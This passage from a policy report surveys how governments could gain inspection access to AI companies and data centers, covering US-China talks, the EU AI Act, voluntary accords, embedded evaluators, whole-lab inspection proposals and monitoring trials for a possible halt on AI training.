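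According to Mint, American and Chinese officials have informally discussed letting each other visit nuclear facilities, an idea the Chinese side first raised in 2026. The possible sites include American national laboratories and their Chinese counterparts. Mint reports that there is no agreement and that neither government had commented. Such visits would not verify any limit, but they would give officials some practice in hosting their rivals.

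This history suggests that China would accept inspectors employed by the agency more readily than the American inspectors the MIRI draft would station at its monitored training sites. The United States has more experience hosting a rival's inspectors, but only under treaties about weapons that the government controlled. American missile contractors had to accept Soviet inspectors because the government was their customer. AI companies sell mostly to private users, so they have more room to resist.

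### Access to AI companies by late 2026

Governments have started to look inside AI companies, mostly domestic ones. An executive order of June 2026 lets American officials ask for early access to new models. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) describes this as a voluntary framework in which the National Security Agency, the government's signals intelligence agency, has a central role.

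No US federal law yet requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would require developers to send the Commerce Department confidential assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Fist, Khan and colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. But federal bills of this kind have stalled in Congress, the Slovenian newspaper Delo reports in *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*.

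The Chinese government has more power over its companies. Delo reports that the government sent officials from its internet regulator and its main planning agency into Chinese laboratories to discuss possible limits on releasing the most advanced models. However, many of the experts best able to test such models work at private institutes that cannot demand access to them or to a company's internal logs. Neither country's domestic oversight gives the other anything to check, but it could help a future agency, because a government that already collects chip and training records could supply them faster.

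The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Under its AI Act of 2024, the European Commission can demand documents and information from developers of general-purpose models. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and request access to the source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026. The act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the scale at which the MIRI draft prohibits training.

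The Commission is a foreign regulator to American and Chinese developers, so the act is a partial exception to the rule that governments inspect only their own companies. Developers submit to it because they want to sell in Europe, and their own governments have conceded nothing. The power to evaluate a model doesn't let European officials count the chips in a data center in Texas or Inner Mongolia, and it does not cover a laboratory that never offered its model in Europe.

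The White House Accord of September 2026 is an agreement between the American government and six large technology companies. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) describes it as voluntary. Accounts of its contents differ. Townhall's opinion column *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) claims that each developer agreed to embed third-party evaluators in its laboratories. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) lists internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor may visit once a year and read what the company has prepared, whereas an embedded evaluator could watch the work as it happens. According to Delo, the accord does not require companies to notify regulators of safety problems and sets no reporting deadlines.

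Anthropic and OpenAI have made a clearer promise, to accept embedded third-party evaluators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the commitment in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match it, ANI reported that month. Such evaluators might eventually do work that a halt treaty needs. Townhall proposes that companies spend at least 75 percent of their computing power on serving users and that the evaluators check this. To do so, they would have to measure how a company divides its chips between research and customers, which is a form of compute accounting. But the company could end the arrangement, and a Chinese official has little reason to rely on a report by people whom an American company let in.

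The United States and China have discussed AI, but neither has given the other inspection access. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Comparing test methods doesn't require either side to show the other a model or a data center. Trump and Xi also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but VOA notes that no written statement after their talks included this.

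Outside experts disagree about how much to ask of the US-China dialogue on AI. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* quotes Chris McGuire, a former American official, who wants agreements that place some constraints on AI development in China and modest ones on American capabilities. The Brookings article objects that this would treat a discussion about reducing risks as an arms control negotiation. In The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, an American and a Chinese scholar recommend protecting nuclear command systems from autonomous attack, keeping humans in control of major cyber operations and opening a military hotline. None of these modest proposals calls for on-site inspections, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

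### Proposals for trial inspections

The most ambitious proposal for reciprocal access is "whole-lab inspection", which two researchers at the Center for AI Safety published in AI Frontiers in August 2026. American and Chinese inspectors would work alongside staff at the other country's leading AI companies and could read, but not change, the companies' internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Many companies already record employees' screens and keystrokes, so the researchers think sharing these systems would be simple. They argue that inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems that conduct AI research on their own, without waiting for new technology.

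The researchers answer the espionage objection by arguing that AI companies leak anyway, because employees change jobs and foreign intelligence services can bribe staff or break into networks. This is plausible, but a government may still prefer the risk of theft to certain disclosure. They also point out that American and Russian inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases for more than two decades. The warheads were covered, however, and the inspectors never read the design files. Of the states in the first table, only Iraq had to open any record that inspectors wanted, and it did so after losing a war. The missile treaties are therefore a good precedent for letting rivals into a data center but a poor one for letting them read a company's messages.

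Other proposals would start with equipment. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends building a pilot data center that can prove what its chips are doing at a reasonable cost. Intelligence agencies would try to defeat its monitoring. This testing is important because most of these technologies are not yet working prototypes. The institute would also use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. It expects intelligence agencies to do much of the checking if governments want a deal before the technology is ready.

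The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* suggests that Australia host voluntary trials. Researchers would install monitoring instruments in working data centers, of which the country has 160, and test whether patterns of electricity use reveal AI training. Australia has no leading AI developer to favor and already hosts 21 monitoring stations for the nuclear test ban, though the article concedes that China would not see an American ally as neutral. The trials could show how often the instruments fail and how much they disrupt customers. They would be politically easy because Australian data centers hold few of the secrets that American and Chinese companies want to protect. For the same reason, they would not show whether those companies would accept the instruments.
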